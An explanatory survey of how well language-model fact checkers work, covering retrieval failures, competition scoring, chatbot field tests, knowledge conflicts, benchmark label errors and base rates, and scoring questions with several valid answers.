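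ElementCheck, the 2026 method from Wang and colleagues that checks simple sentences whole, keeps the full sentence available even when it checks the parts separately. If it refutes any part, it treats the whole sentence as refuted. If some parts remain uncertain, it rewrites them as fuller claims and searches again. This should prevent many mistakes caused by missing context, but the program could still choose the wrong meaning of "cost" with the full TARP sentence available.

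### When retrieved evidence makes verdicts worse

We might expect a checker with search results to do at least as well as one without them. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that this depends heavily on the claims. They gave two Llama 3.1 models, both from 2024, the same claims with and without documents from a keyword search. The percentages are the share of correct verdicts:

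| Claims | Llama 8B, claim only | Llama 8B, with search | Llama 70B, claim only | Llama 70B, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC (claims from the web) | 31.0% | 52.6% | 64.0% | 70.8% |
| SciFact (biomedical claims by experts) | 46.0% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims, checked with Wikipedia) | 39.0% | 42.9% | 24.0% | 44.2% |
| ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate) | 52.6% | 28.2% | 53.9% | 34.5% |

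For ClimateCheck, the search results cut the larger model's accuracy by 19 percentage points and the smaller one's by 24. The system had to search 394,000 scientific abstracts for evidence on claims in casual posts, which use very different words from the abstracts. The first five search results contained only about 6% of the relevant abstracts, so the models mostly read documents that didn't settle the claim.

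The researchers also replaced the search results with evidence that human annotators had chosen. This raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points across the four sets of claims. They concluded that finding evidence is the main bottleneck.

That conclusion is less convincing for ClimateCheck. The gains there were 14 and 15 points, which would bring the models to roughly 42% and 50%, still below their scores with no evidence. (The estimate is rough because this comparison used a slightly different search method.) Some of the difficulty may come from reading the abstracts or from the reference labels. Some verdicts can also be predicted from the wording of the posts. A simple classifier trained on labelled posts was right 60% of the time without any evidence.

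Newer systems still had this problem. When Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test with a leading closed model, it too did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone. On AVeriTeC, a program that could search several times did better than one that searched once, but still did much worse than a checker given the annotators' evidence.

### Scores on real-world claims

A checker can also give the right verdict for a bad reason. If most claims in a test are false, for example, it can score well by answering "refuted" every time. The annual AVeriTeC competition therefore counts a verdict only if it is correct and the system found enough of the evidence annotators collected.

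*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a winning score of 33.17%. A correct verdict with inadequate evidence scored nothing, so the winner's share of correct verdicts could be higher than that. The 2025 rules allowed only models with downloadable weights, running on one graphics card, with a limit of one minute per claim. This excluded the most capable models, so a higher score is possible.

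The results also depend on how the organisers compare evidence. The previous year's method measured how similar the wording was, while the 2025 method used a model judge to compare facts. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, lists both scores for five systems. The winner ranked fourth under the old method, and the system that ranked first under it, with 0.49, came last under the new one, with 0.20.

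Rankings also change between subjects. In the tests by Usmanova and colleagues, SANCTUARY, another system from the 2025 competition, gave the right verdict on 70% of SciFact claims but only 37% of ClimateCheck claims. On AVeriTeC, it was right 71% of the time and the competition's winner 61%, but the winner's evidence matched the annotators' evidence better.

The 2026 competition used claims that combine text and images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner scored 54.55% and the organisers' own system scored 11.36%. Verdict accuracy alone would have been a poor measure, because always answering "refuted" would have given the right verdict on 78% of the test claims.

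The evidence requirement wasn't very strict, though. A system had to find at least 30% of the reference evidence, and a typical claim had about three pieces, so finding one could be enough. The score can't be compared directly with the 2025 result because the claims, rules and evidence all differed.

Some failures came from badly saved web pages. The organisers supplied a collection of saved pages, but some were empty because of login screens, and others contained little except menus and cookie notices. The winning team downloaded the pages again with better software, which increased the text available for checking the written part of the test claims by 24.4%. A checker that receives only a cookie notice may return "not enough evidence" even though the answer is on the original page.

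### Copies that look like confirmation

Even a checker that reads pages correctly can misjudge how much evidence they provide. People tend to believe a claim more when several websites report it, but this makes much less sense if the sites copied each other than if they investigated the claim separately.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each site reports such claims correctly 70% of the time. If one site reports that the claim is true, the odds in its favour are 0.7 to 0.3, so the probability that it is true is 70%. If three sites report the same thing independently, the odds are multiplied together:

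$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3 \approx 12.7$$

The probability is then about 93%. If two of the sites copied the first, it stays at 70%. A checker that counts all three sites as separate sources will be much too confident.

Copies can be hard to recognise, as when other websites reproduce scripted Chinese state news. Propaganda can also look like it comes from a respected source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment there. The story came from a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point*. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media then spread the video. When researchers asked Meta AI about the story, its answer attributed the claim to *Le Point* and did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph.

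A fact checker's search may return the same web pages that the model learned a mistake from, or other pages with the same origin. So when the model's first answer agrees with the search results, both may come from a single source.

### Claims that nobody has checked yet

New claims are also hard to check, because false reports may be online for days before anyone publishes a correction. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist yet. In early 2009, for example, no source could have given the final cost of TARP. The sensible verdict then is often "not enough evidence", but chatbots now decline to answer less often than they used to.

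NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers containing false information rose from 18% to 35%, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Over the same period, the chatbots gained web search, and The Decoder reports that the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

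False answers nearly doubled partly because the chatbots declined fewer questions, so they had not become twice as bad at judging claims. In 2024 they gave false answers to 18% of all questions, but they answered only 69%, so about 26% of their answers were false. In 2025 they answered every question, and 35% of their answers were false. The share of all questions on which they rejected the falsehood also rose, from about 51% to 65%. Web search and fewer refusals therefore produced both more corrections and more false answers.

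In a working paper cited by NPR, Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and co-authors found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This is usually the case just after someone invents a story, because the inventor may be the only person writing about it.

### When evidence conflicts with memory

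A checker may find good evidence but still give a conflicting answer that the model learned in training. It may also abandon a correct answer because of a bad document.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, for both tendencies. The test used 450 questions, such as who directed a film. Before each question, the model read one sentence that gave a false answer, such as that David Nutter had directed a film that was really by Gus Trikonis.

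Claude gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. In another version, each model first answered the question from memory. The researcher then told it that a new source disagreed, showed it the false sentence and asked again. Answering first made the models somewhat more resistant, but Claude still followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

After giving their own answers, all five models followed the false sentence less often when the subject's Wikipedia page had more readers. The difference was largest for Llama 4 Maverick, which followed it for 85% of the obscure subjects and 54% of the popular ones.

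The instructions in the prompt mattered even more. In a smaller experiment, the models followed the false sentence nearly every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

The models may not have believed all these sentences, since a sentence followed by a question looks like a reading exercise, in which the right response is to use the text. But developers often give automated checkers similar instructions, so a false search result could easily determine the verdict.

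The experiment used only false sentences, so it doesn't test whether models also resist accurate corrections. They probably do in some cases, because an accurate document can conflict with a popular myth a model has learned, just as a false one can conflict with a fact it has learned. If models resist new information more when the subject is famous, correcting well-known myths may be harder than correcting obscure mistakes.

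Automated fact checkers may also go wrong on facts that change over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were hardest to persuade with new text when a fact was changeable or disputed, and that this was a better predictor than the subject's popularity. The cost of TARP is such a fact, since its official estimate changed repeatedly. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to a subject's database entry, but most of those questions were about stable facts, such as the author of a book, so the two results may be compatible.

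Weak knowledge creates the opposite danger, that a model will accept misleading evidence. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave models conflicting documents in two languages and found that they were least accurate when their own answers were wrong in both languages, because they had no correct memory to help them resist the misleading documents. This fits the Learn2Discern results, in which models made the best use of outside claims on subjects where their own knowledge was already strong.

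Models can also misread evidence that doesn't conflict with anything they know. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis checked individual claims in Google's AI summaries against the cited sources, and NPR reports that about one claim in nine had no support there. Most of the unsupported claims were missing a citation, and only a small fraction were invented. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, organised a larger study in which professional journalists examined more than 3,000 answers to news questions from AI assistants. It reports serious sourcing problems in a third of the answers.

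### Two field tests from August 2026

In two tests published in August 2026, popular chatbots answered questions about recent falsehoods. NPR, the American public radio network, worked with NewsGuard and concluded that the chatbots did surprisingly well. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found dozens of major errors and warned people not to rely on chatbots as fact checkers.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that presupposed the story, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it. In mid-July they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. They also collected results from four search engines and the AI summaries that three of those engines display above the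 links.

An answer counted as a successful correction if it opened with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, analysed the story or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. If it met only one or two of these conditions, NPR called it muddled and counted it as a failure.

On average, the chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries did so less often, though still in most cases. Google's summaries were usually right, but Microsoft Bing's failed most of the time, although they appeared for fewer than half of the questions.

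NPR also compared how often each tool failed to challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots did better than ordinary search results, and the summaries did worse. This comparison was generous to the search engines, because a page of results passed if it contained one relevant link that didn't repeat the false story, even though the user would still have to choose that link.

The chatbots and the search engines linked to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates. But these sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. They may have caused the failures, or they may have been more common for stories with few reliable sources.

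From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking. They put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their own article, and again afterwards. In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors.

Of the 39 entries on Full Fact's list, 33 describe errors from before the article appeared and six describe later ones. An entry can cover several models, such as the one on Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

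Some models corrected themselves once the article was online, often by citing it. Every model that had made a mistake about the Ryanair picture got it right the second time. But two Gemini models still said that an AI-generated picture of Earth was a real photograph from the Artemis II space mission. Grok corrected a false quotation that it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said that he wasn't the mayor.

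### Why the tests leave different impressions

The results are compatible. NPR tested a fixed set of questions, so it could report a success rate. Full Fact counted 39 errors but did not give the total number of answers, and 39 errors would be a poor result in 100 answers but a good one in 5,000.

Full Fact also asked its first questions just before it published a correction, when they were hardest to answer. NewsGuard had already investigated all of the stories in the other test, and some had been circulating for months, so the chatbots were more likely to find a correction.

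The kind of claim was different too, since 27 of the 33 early entries on Full Fact's list concern pictures or videos. A chatbot can correct a false story about a monastery by finding a news report, but it may find nothing written about a new fake picture. OpenAI also pointed out that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files, so a model may have had to answer without seeing the picture.

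The tests also used different versions of the chatbots. Full Fact accessed the models through the companies' developer interfaces, and two of its three Gemini models were from an older generation. OpenAI and Google both objected that most people don't use their products this way. NPR and NewsGuard instead tested the chatbots themselves.

Easier wording probably doesn't explain why the chatbots did better in NPR's test than in Full Fact's. Half of NPR's questions presupposed the false story, which should have made its test harder, while Full Fact's questions were all neutral.

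The corrections that followed Full Fact's articles show that chatbots can find and repeat a professional's verdict, which helps people who ask after the verdict is published. They are weaker evidence that chatbots can check a claim themselves. Google's reply that Gemini "consistently debunked" the claims in a new test has the same problem, because Google ran the test after Full Fact had contacted the company, when Gemini could have found many of the published fact checks.

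## How reliable are the labels that fact checkers are scored against?

Test sets for fact checkers contain a fair number of wrong labels, along with claims that careful people label differently. If a true claim is labeled "refuted", a checker that correctly answers "supported" loses a point. Many test sets also contain far more false claims than ordinary text does, so scores on them are a poor guide to how a checker would do elsewhere.

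### Wrong labels and ambiguous claims

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for label errors in 1,749 items from 14 test sets. Each item pairs a document with a statement, and its label records whether the document supports the statement.

Checking an item by hand took about four minutes, so the researchers used models to pick out items with suspicious labels. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B each gave a verdict on every item, with reasons. At least one model disagreed with the label on 40% of items. A model judge then graded the reasons for completeness, logic and faithfulness, which left 344 items where the reasoning passed on all three.

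Two of the researchers read the model's reasoning for each of these items. When both found it correct and saw nothing debatable, they counted the original label as wrong (117 items, 6.7% of the total). When both rejected the reasoning and saw nothing debatable, they counted the model as wrong (68 items). They classed the other 159 items (9.1%) as ambiguous. The label was wrong more often than the model in these disputes. The counts before and after cleaning imply that most of the wrong labels were "not supported" when the document did support the statement.

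Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items by their main cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Language | 29.6% | A word or sentence has more than one reasonable reading |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The reader has to know that the "Red Devils" are Manchester United |
| Numbers | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the statement gives 1000 |
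| Other | 2.5% | |

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of nine models, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed first. MiniCheck, a small model fine-tuned for this task, had been second with an F1 score of 73.4, ahead of OpenAI's o1 with 72.7. After cleaning, o1 was second with 85.4 and MiniCheck was fifth with 81.2.

The cleaning method probably helped o1. An item could change only if one of the four large models disagreed with its label, so the changes tend to favour models that reason like those four. The researchers left the four out of the ranking, but two of them come from the same company as o1. On the ambiguous items, o1 scored only 9.4, far worse than random guessing. The researchers suggest this is because test sets label ambiguous cases differently. A simpler explanation is that items were put in this group because a model similar to o1 had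 already disagreed with their labels.

### What wrong labels do to a score

If 6.7% of the labels are wrong, a checker that never makes a mistake scores 93.3%. A checker can score higher only by matching some of the wrong labels. To score 96% on the 1,749 items, it would have to match at least 47 of the 117 wrong labels.

Ambiguous items lower the expected score further. Only 1,473 items have clear and correct labels. A perfect checker that matched the labels on half of the ambiguous items would score about 89%. A lead of two or three points over another checker could therefore come from luck on the ambiguous items.

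For a checker that makes mistakes, suppose there are two possible labels and a fraction *e* of them are wrong at random. A checker with true accuracy *a* earns a point when it and the label are both right, or both wrong:

$$\text{score} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

With *e* = 0.067, a checker that is really 95% accurate scores 89.0%, and one that is 90% accurate scores 84.6%. Random label errors therefore shrink the gap between two checkers but don't, on average, change their order. The order is more likely to change when one checker makes the same mistakes as the annotators, perhaps because it was trained on similar labels.

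### Most published fact checks are of false claims

Journalists choose to check claims they have some reason to doubt. ClaimReview is a shared format that fact-checking organisations use to tag their articles for search engines. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, collected 251,326 claims from it. The organisations had rated more than 75% of these false or misleading. In a subset of 214,646 claims, the ratings were 76.3% false or misleading, 19.4% unclear or mixed, and 4.3% true.

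A program that answered "false" to every claim would score 76% on that subset, or 95% if the test's designers dropped the unclear claims.

The share of true claims also depends on who does the checking. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found that Snopes, an American site that investigates rumours, rated a claim true or mostly true in 29% of its articles, compared with 11% at PolitiFact. Community Notes, the system through which users of X correct posts, can't display a note that confirms a post (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*), so a test set built only from displayed notes would have no confirmed true claims.

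In ordinary text, most claims are probably true. Suppose that 5% are false. The program that always answers "false" would then score 5%.

A more realistic checker might be right 90% of the time on true claims and 90% of the time on false ones. Its accuracy is then 90% on any mixture, but its precision, here the share of the claims it flags that really are false, depends heavily on the fraction *f* of claims that are false:

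$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.9f}{0.9f + 0.1(1-f)}$$

This is what happens with 1,000 claims:

| Share of claims that are false | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision | Share of unflagged claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 675 | 25 | 96% | 75% |
| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% | 99% |

When 5% of claims are false, about two out of three warnings are mistaken, so an editor who investigated every warning would spend most of the time on true claims. When 75% are false, the warnings are reliable, but a quarter of the claims the checker passes are false.

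The 50% row is close to the mix of true and false claims that people ask chatbots about, at least on X. Wack and Warren collected posts from January and February 2026 about which users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, something like "is this true?" Grok judged 19,042 of them true or false, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". Some of the verdicts are surely wrong. Another company's model, using web search, checked a sample and agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Even so, the share of true claims is far higher than in ClaimReview.

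A test should have a similar mix of true and false claims to the text the checker will work on. A tool that answers questions from doubtful readers needs a test with many true claims, and a program that checks every sentence a chatbot writes needs one with even more.

### Claims that nobody could judge

Some test items don't contain enough information for anyone to label them. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 misinformation datasets, gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator.

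Eight people labelled a total of 1,230 short claims from 29 datasets, and a model labelled a larger sample. They decided whether each claim could be judged as it stood, only with a web search, or not at all. Every annotator found that at least half of the claims could not be judged without looking for evidence.

Web search helped, but most datasets still failed what the researchers call a generous standard, that people should be able to judge at least 75% of a dataset's claims with a search. LIAR, a well-known collection of PolitiFact claims, was among those that failed. The few that passed included FEVER and HoVer, which use Wikipedia.

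A claim's label may be right even if the dataset omits who made the claim and when. The journalist who checked the original statement had that information, but an automated checker given only the sentence does not. If it labels the claim correctly, it must be relying on chance, a memorized copy of the published fact check or some other clue.

Thibault and colleagues found clues to the labels in several datasets. They trained a simple classifier using only the 40 most common words in each dataset, after removing words such as "the". In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, nearly all tweets that mention politicians other than Donald Trump are labeled "false", and those that mention marijuana are labeled "true". In two other collections, Twitter15 and Twitter16, the first three digits of a tweet's ID number were enough to predict many of the labels. These digits reflect when someone posted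 the tweet, so they can give away the label if researchers collected true and false tweets at different times.

Seo and colleagues had removed most claims of this kind before they began, using a model that discarded about 42% of their original statements as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They warn that the figure of 16% for wrong and ambiguous items therefore doesn't apply to the original test sets, which may well have more problems.

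### How often professional fact checkers agree

Many reference labels come from professional fact checkers, who sometimes disagree. Chloe Lim compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker. According to *FACTors* (2025), a study of fact-checking organisations, Lim found only 77 overlapping claims among 1,503 fact checks from 2013 to 2016, and the two organisations agreed on 49 of the 77 (64%).

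The abstract of an early version of Lim's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), reports agreement of 0.52 between fact-checking organisations, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and describes this as much lower than social scientists would accept. The published version, Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), is less critical. It found that the organisations agreed fairly well on clear cases and disagreed mostly about statements in the middle of the truthfulness scale.

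The study revived an argument among fact checkers about graded ratings. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", while the Post gives a misleading statement between one and four "Pinocchios". Bill Adair, who devised PolitiFact's scale, told the journalism institute Poynter (2017) that ratings aren't perfect but help readers who want to know how accurate a statement is.

If the scales cause most of the disagreement, organisations should agree more once researchers allow for them. Lee and colleagues tested this with 749 Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 that had a match at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521, or 69.6%. Merging "mostly true" with "true" and "mostly false" with "false" raised agreement only to 74.2%. The researchers then read the 228 pairs with different ratings and gave these reasons:

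| Reason for the different rating | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "satire" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different things | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| One organisation checked before the evidence was available | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

According to one comparison of their ratings, Snopes and PolitiFact agree very well. That is reassuring for readers, but it overstates how consistent the ratings are as reference labels. Leaving out 57 pairs that weren't really the same claim, the two sites gave identical ratings to 75% of the rest. For example, both rejected the claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, but Snopes rated it "false" and PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because lawmakers' office budgets had risen. The claim's label in a test set would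 therefore depend on which site the test set was built from.

In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) argue that the choice of claims to check matters as well as the rating scales. The Post tried to list every false or misleading statement Trump made as president and counted 30,573. PolitiFact checked far fewer statements, mostly ones it considered newsworthy. Of the 513 Trump statements PolitiFact rated "half true" or worse, 77.4% were also on the Post's list. This overlap is much larger than the one Lim found, because the Post was no longer selecting a few statements to check.

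Markowitz and colleagues found that the Washington Post and PolitiFact agreed moderately on how deceptive a statement was and almost completely on whether it was deceptive at all. But the almost complete agreement was nearly guaranteed, because the Post's list contained only statements it had judged false or misleading, and the comparison excluded those that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true".

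Two organisations rarely check the same statement because each chooses its own claims. When they do check the same statement and rate it differently, the reason is probably their rating scales or the focus of each article.

Experts can also disagree when they use the same scale and the same evidence. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five experts each checked the same five medical claims against the same research abstracts. Their agreement remained low after several rounds of discussion and changes to the task. Five claims are too few to estimate how often experts disagree in general.

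*NewsBench* (2026) reports agreement of 0.39 between experts who judged news claims true or false. They disagreed mostly about how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most" requires.

Low agreement between people also changes what counts as a good score for a model. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact checkers rated 188 posts and agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok 3 agreed with a fact checker 57.9% of the time, which is about as often as the professionals agreed with each other, though it would look poor without that comparison.

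### Are factual claims easier to label?

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether factual claims produce more agreement than opinions, among people or models. It splits reviewers' comments on papers submitted to two AI conferences into 800 claims. Objective claims were about something in the submission, such as a missing comparison, while subjective ones were judgements, such as how novel the work was.

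GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the authors' reply to the reviewer and labelled the claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. They disagreed on 184 of 444 objective claims (41.4%) and 136 of 356 subjective ones (38.2%).

The difference of about three points is evidence against the assumption that factual claims are much easier to label. But its margin of error is about seven points, so it doesn't show that they are harder.

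Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that both models tend to call vague claims "partially supported" or "not determined". If so, the models agree about subjective claims partly because they avoid a firm verdict. This is more plausible than the researchers' other suggestion, that objective claims cause disagreement because a labeller has to find one fact in a long paper and two models may find different passages. That can't be the main reason here, since the models were reading the authors' replies and not the papers.

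When people labelled 300 of the claims themselves, they matched the benchmark's labels on 90.5% of the objective claims and 90.1% of the subjective ones, so the labels were about equally reliable for both.

The choice of evidence affected the labels much more than the type of claim did. The researchers made a second set of labels by having the same two models read the papers instead of the replies, again with a person settling disagreements. The two labels matched for only 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%), when we would expect about 20% by chance given how often each label appears in each set. One reason is that the papers often couldn't settle whether a claim was true. Of the labels based on papers, 359 were "not determined", compared with 84 of those based on replies.

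### An "ambiguous" label

One remedy is to give unclear claims their own label, so that a checker doesn't gain or lose points by luck when either answer is defensible.

People disagree about which claims are ambiguous. When pairs of researchers first examined the 344 suspicious items for Seo and colleagues, they agreed on only 52.4%. Wack and Warren had two people sort 100 of Grok's replies into true, false, mixed and declined. When both chose true or false, they agreed 99% of the time, but across all four categories they agreed 84% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a reply was mixed. A checker could also avoid difficult claims by labeling them "ambiguous", so its score on the clear ones needs to be reported separately.

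Some organisations avoid the problem by writing their verdicts as sentences. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study with fact checkers, gives Full Fact and the Italian site Pagella Politica as examples. A sentence can specify which part of a claim is true, though one fact checker warned that loaded verbs could manipulate readers' emotions. Sentences are also harder to use in a test set, because someone has to decide whether two of them mean the same thing.

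### More annotators

Several annotators can correct each other's slips. If three people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Reliable labels don't all have to come from experts. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings of 207 news articles by 1,128 Americans, who saw only the headline and opening sentences, with ratings by three professional fact checkers, who researched the articles. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other.

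Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most annotators share, such as a popular medical myth.

*Peerify* used two models, GPT-5-mini and Claude, as annotators, and a person settled their disagreements. On the labels based on authors' replies, GPT-5-mini matched the final label for 80% of the claims and Claude for 77%. The person rejected both models' answers in 26 of the 320 disputes. Nobody routinely checked the 480 claims on which the models agreed.

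### Audits by model judges

Models can find mistakes that experts miss. *NewsBench* describes a review of more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and a model judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For instance, one claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

Both this review and the one by Seo and colleagues looked only at items where a model disagreed with the label, so nobody examines an item if the annotators and all the models accept the same myth. Seo and colleagues did not inspect 1,405 of their 1,749 items, where they expected few problems based on preliminary experiments. If 2% of those labels were wrong, the 28 additional errors would raise the overall error rate from 6.7% to 8.3%.

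The danger is greatest when the auditor resembles the model under test. A shared mistake can then survive in the labels and also count as a correct answer. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) measures how far two checkers share errors with

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the share of claims on which the two checkers are both right or both wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Suppose each checker is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81% of claims and both wrong on 1%, so *c*_exp is 0.82. If they are both wrong on 5%, *c*_obs is 0.90 and κ is about 0.44. Raw agreement would be misleading, because two accurate checkers agree often even if they share no errors.

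This measure also relies on the labels. Two perfect checkers would both be marked wrong on the 117 items that Seo and colleagues found mislabelled. Although neither had made an error, their κ would be 1, as if they had made identical errors.

People therefore have to check some items that every model accepted. At four minutes per item, two people could each review a random 200 of the 1,405 uninspected items in about 13 hours. If they found no wrong labels, the error rate among the 1,405 would very probably be below 1.5%.

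## What counts as correct when a question has many valid answers?

Scoring against a test set with no wrong labels can still reject a good answer, because many questions have more than one valid answer and the test set may list only one. How to score these questions depends on why they have several answers. "Which countries border Switzerland?" has five correct answers, but evidence can't establish any answer to "Is cubist art beautiful?"

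### Five kinds of question

| Question | Why one answer isn't enough | Is there a ground truth? | What form does it take? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which countries border Switzerland? | Several items are correct | Yes | A set: Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Liechtenstein |
| What is the capital of Georgia? | The question is ambiguous | Yes, for each reading | A set of readings: Tbilisi for the country, Atlanta for the US state |
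| Which side of the road do people drive on? | The answer depends on place and time | Yes, for a given place and date | A dated answer: in Sweden, the right since September 1967 and the left before that |
| Why did woolly mammoths die out? | Experts disagree about the evidence | Yes, but nobody has established it | A range of positions, with the evidence for each |
| Is cubist art beautiful? | It is a question of taste | No | None |

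The question of what killed the mammoths has a true answer, but researchers disagree about how much human hunting and a warming climate each contributed. The best available reference for checking an answer is the range of explanations that the evidence leaves open. This range excludes explanations that the evidence has ruled out, even if many people believe them.

Whether cubism is beautiful has no single correct answer, but a scorer can still check the facts in an answer, such as who painted a picture or what critics wrote about it.

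Some questions have many valid answers for more than one reason. The answer to "What did the 2008 bank rescue cost?" depends on both the meaning of "cost" and the date of the estimate.

A question can have several correct answers without being ambiguous. The Colosseum is in Rome, in Italy and in Europe, and all three answers are true at once. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, therefore call a question ambiguous only if some of its valid answers can't all be true under a single interpretation. By this definition, 206 questions in one test set that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not ambiguous. One of them was about where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and annotators had answered with a peak, a state and a country. A chatbot that treated such questions as ambiguous would keep needlessly asking users what they meant.

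### Exact match and lists of answers

The simplest scoring method, exact match, gives credit only if an answer is identical to the one in the answer key. It would reject "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" if the key had "Michael Jordan", so test designers often list several acceptable forms of a name. This doesn't help when the key leaves out a different valid answer.

Such omissions are probably common. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had annotators search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to questions that people had typed into Google. Of the 2,004 questions in their test set, 24% had two answers, 16% had three and 16% had four or more. Suppose the key had only one of the valid answers to each question, chosen at random, and a perfect system also chose one at random. Counting the last group as having four answers each, the system would score

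$$0.44 + \frac{0.24}{2} + \frac{0.16}{3} + \frac{0.16}{4} \approx 0.65$$

A real answer key is more likely to contain the obvious answer, and some accept several, so the actual limit should be higher than 65%. Still, a system could lose many points on this test without making a mistake.

If the full set of answers is known, a scorer can use precision and recall. Suppose a model lists France, Germany and Spain as Switzerland's neighbours. Its precision is 2/3 because two of its three answers are right, and its recall is 2/5 because it found two of the five neighbours. The F1 score is 0.5.

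These measures fail if the scorer misjudges what the user wanted. "France" is a complete answer to "Name a country that borders Switzerland", although its recall is only 20%. Nobody can calculate recall for "How should I organise my desk?", because nobody can list every good suggestion.

### Pairing each answer with a reading

Min and colleagues required a system to pair each answer to an ambiguous question with a more specific question that it answers. One question in their collection asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in British cinemas on 16 November. The system should return two questions, one about the premiere and one about the cinema release, each with its date.

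The score for each pair is

$$c_i = \max_{j}\; \mathbb{1}[y_i \in \bar{Y}_j]\; f(x_i, \bar{x}_j)$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the system's rewritten question and *y*ᵢ is its answer. For each reading *j*, the key contains a reference question and a list of acceptable answers. The term in brackets is 1 if the system's answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't, and *f* measures how similar the two questions are, from 0 to 1. Precision is the sum of the scores divided by the number of pairs the system gave, and recall is the same sum divided by the number of pairs in the key.

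A system that gave only the cinema date, with a perfectly rewritten question, would have a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 score of 0.67. A system that gave both dates but paired each with the wrong question would get full marks if the scorer compared only the answers. Comparing the questions as well reveals the mistake.

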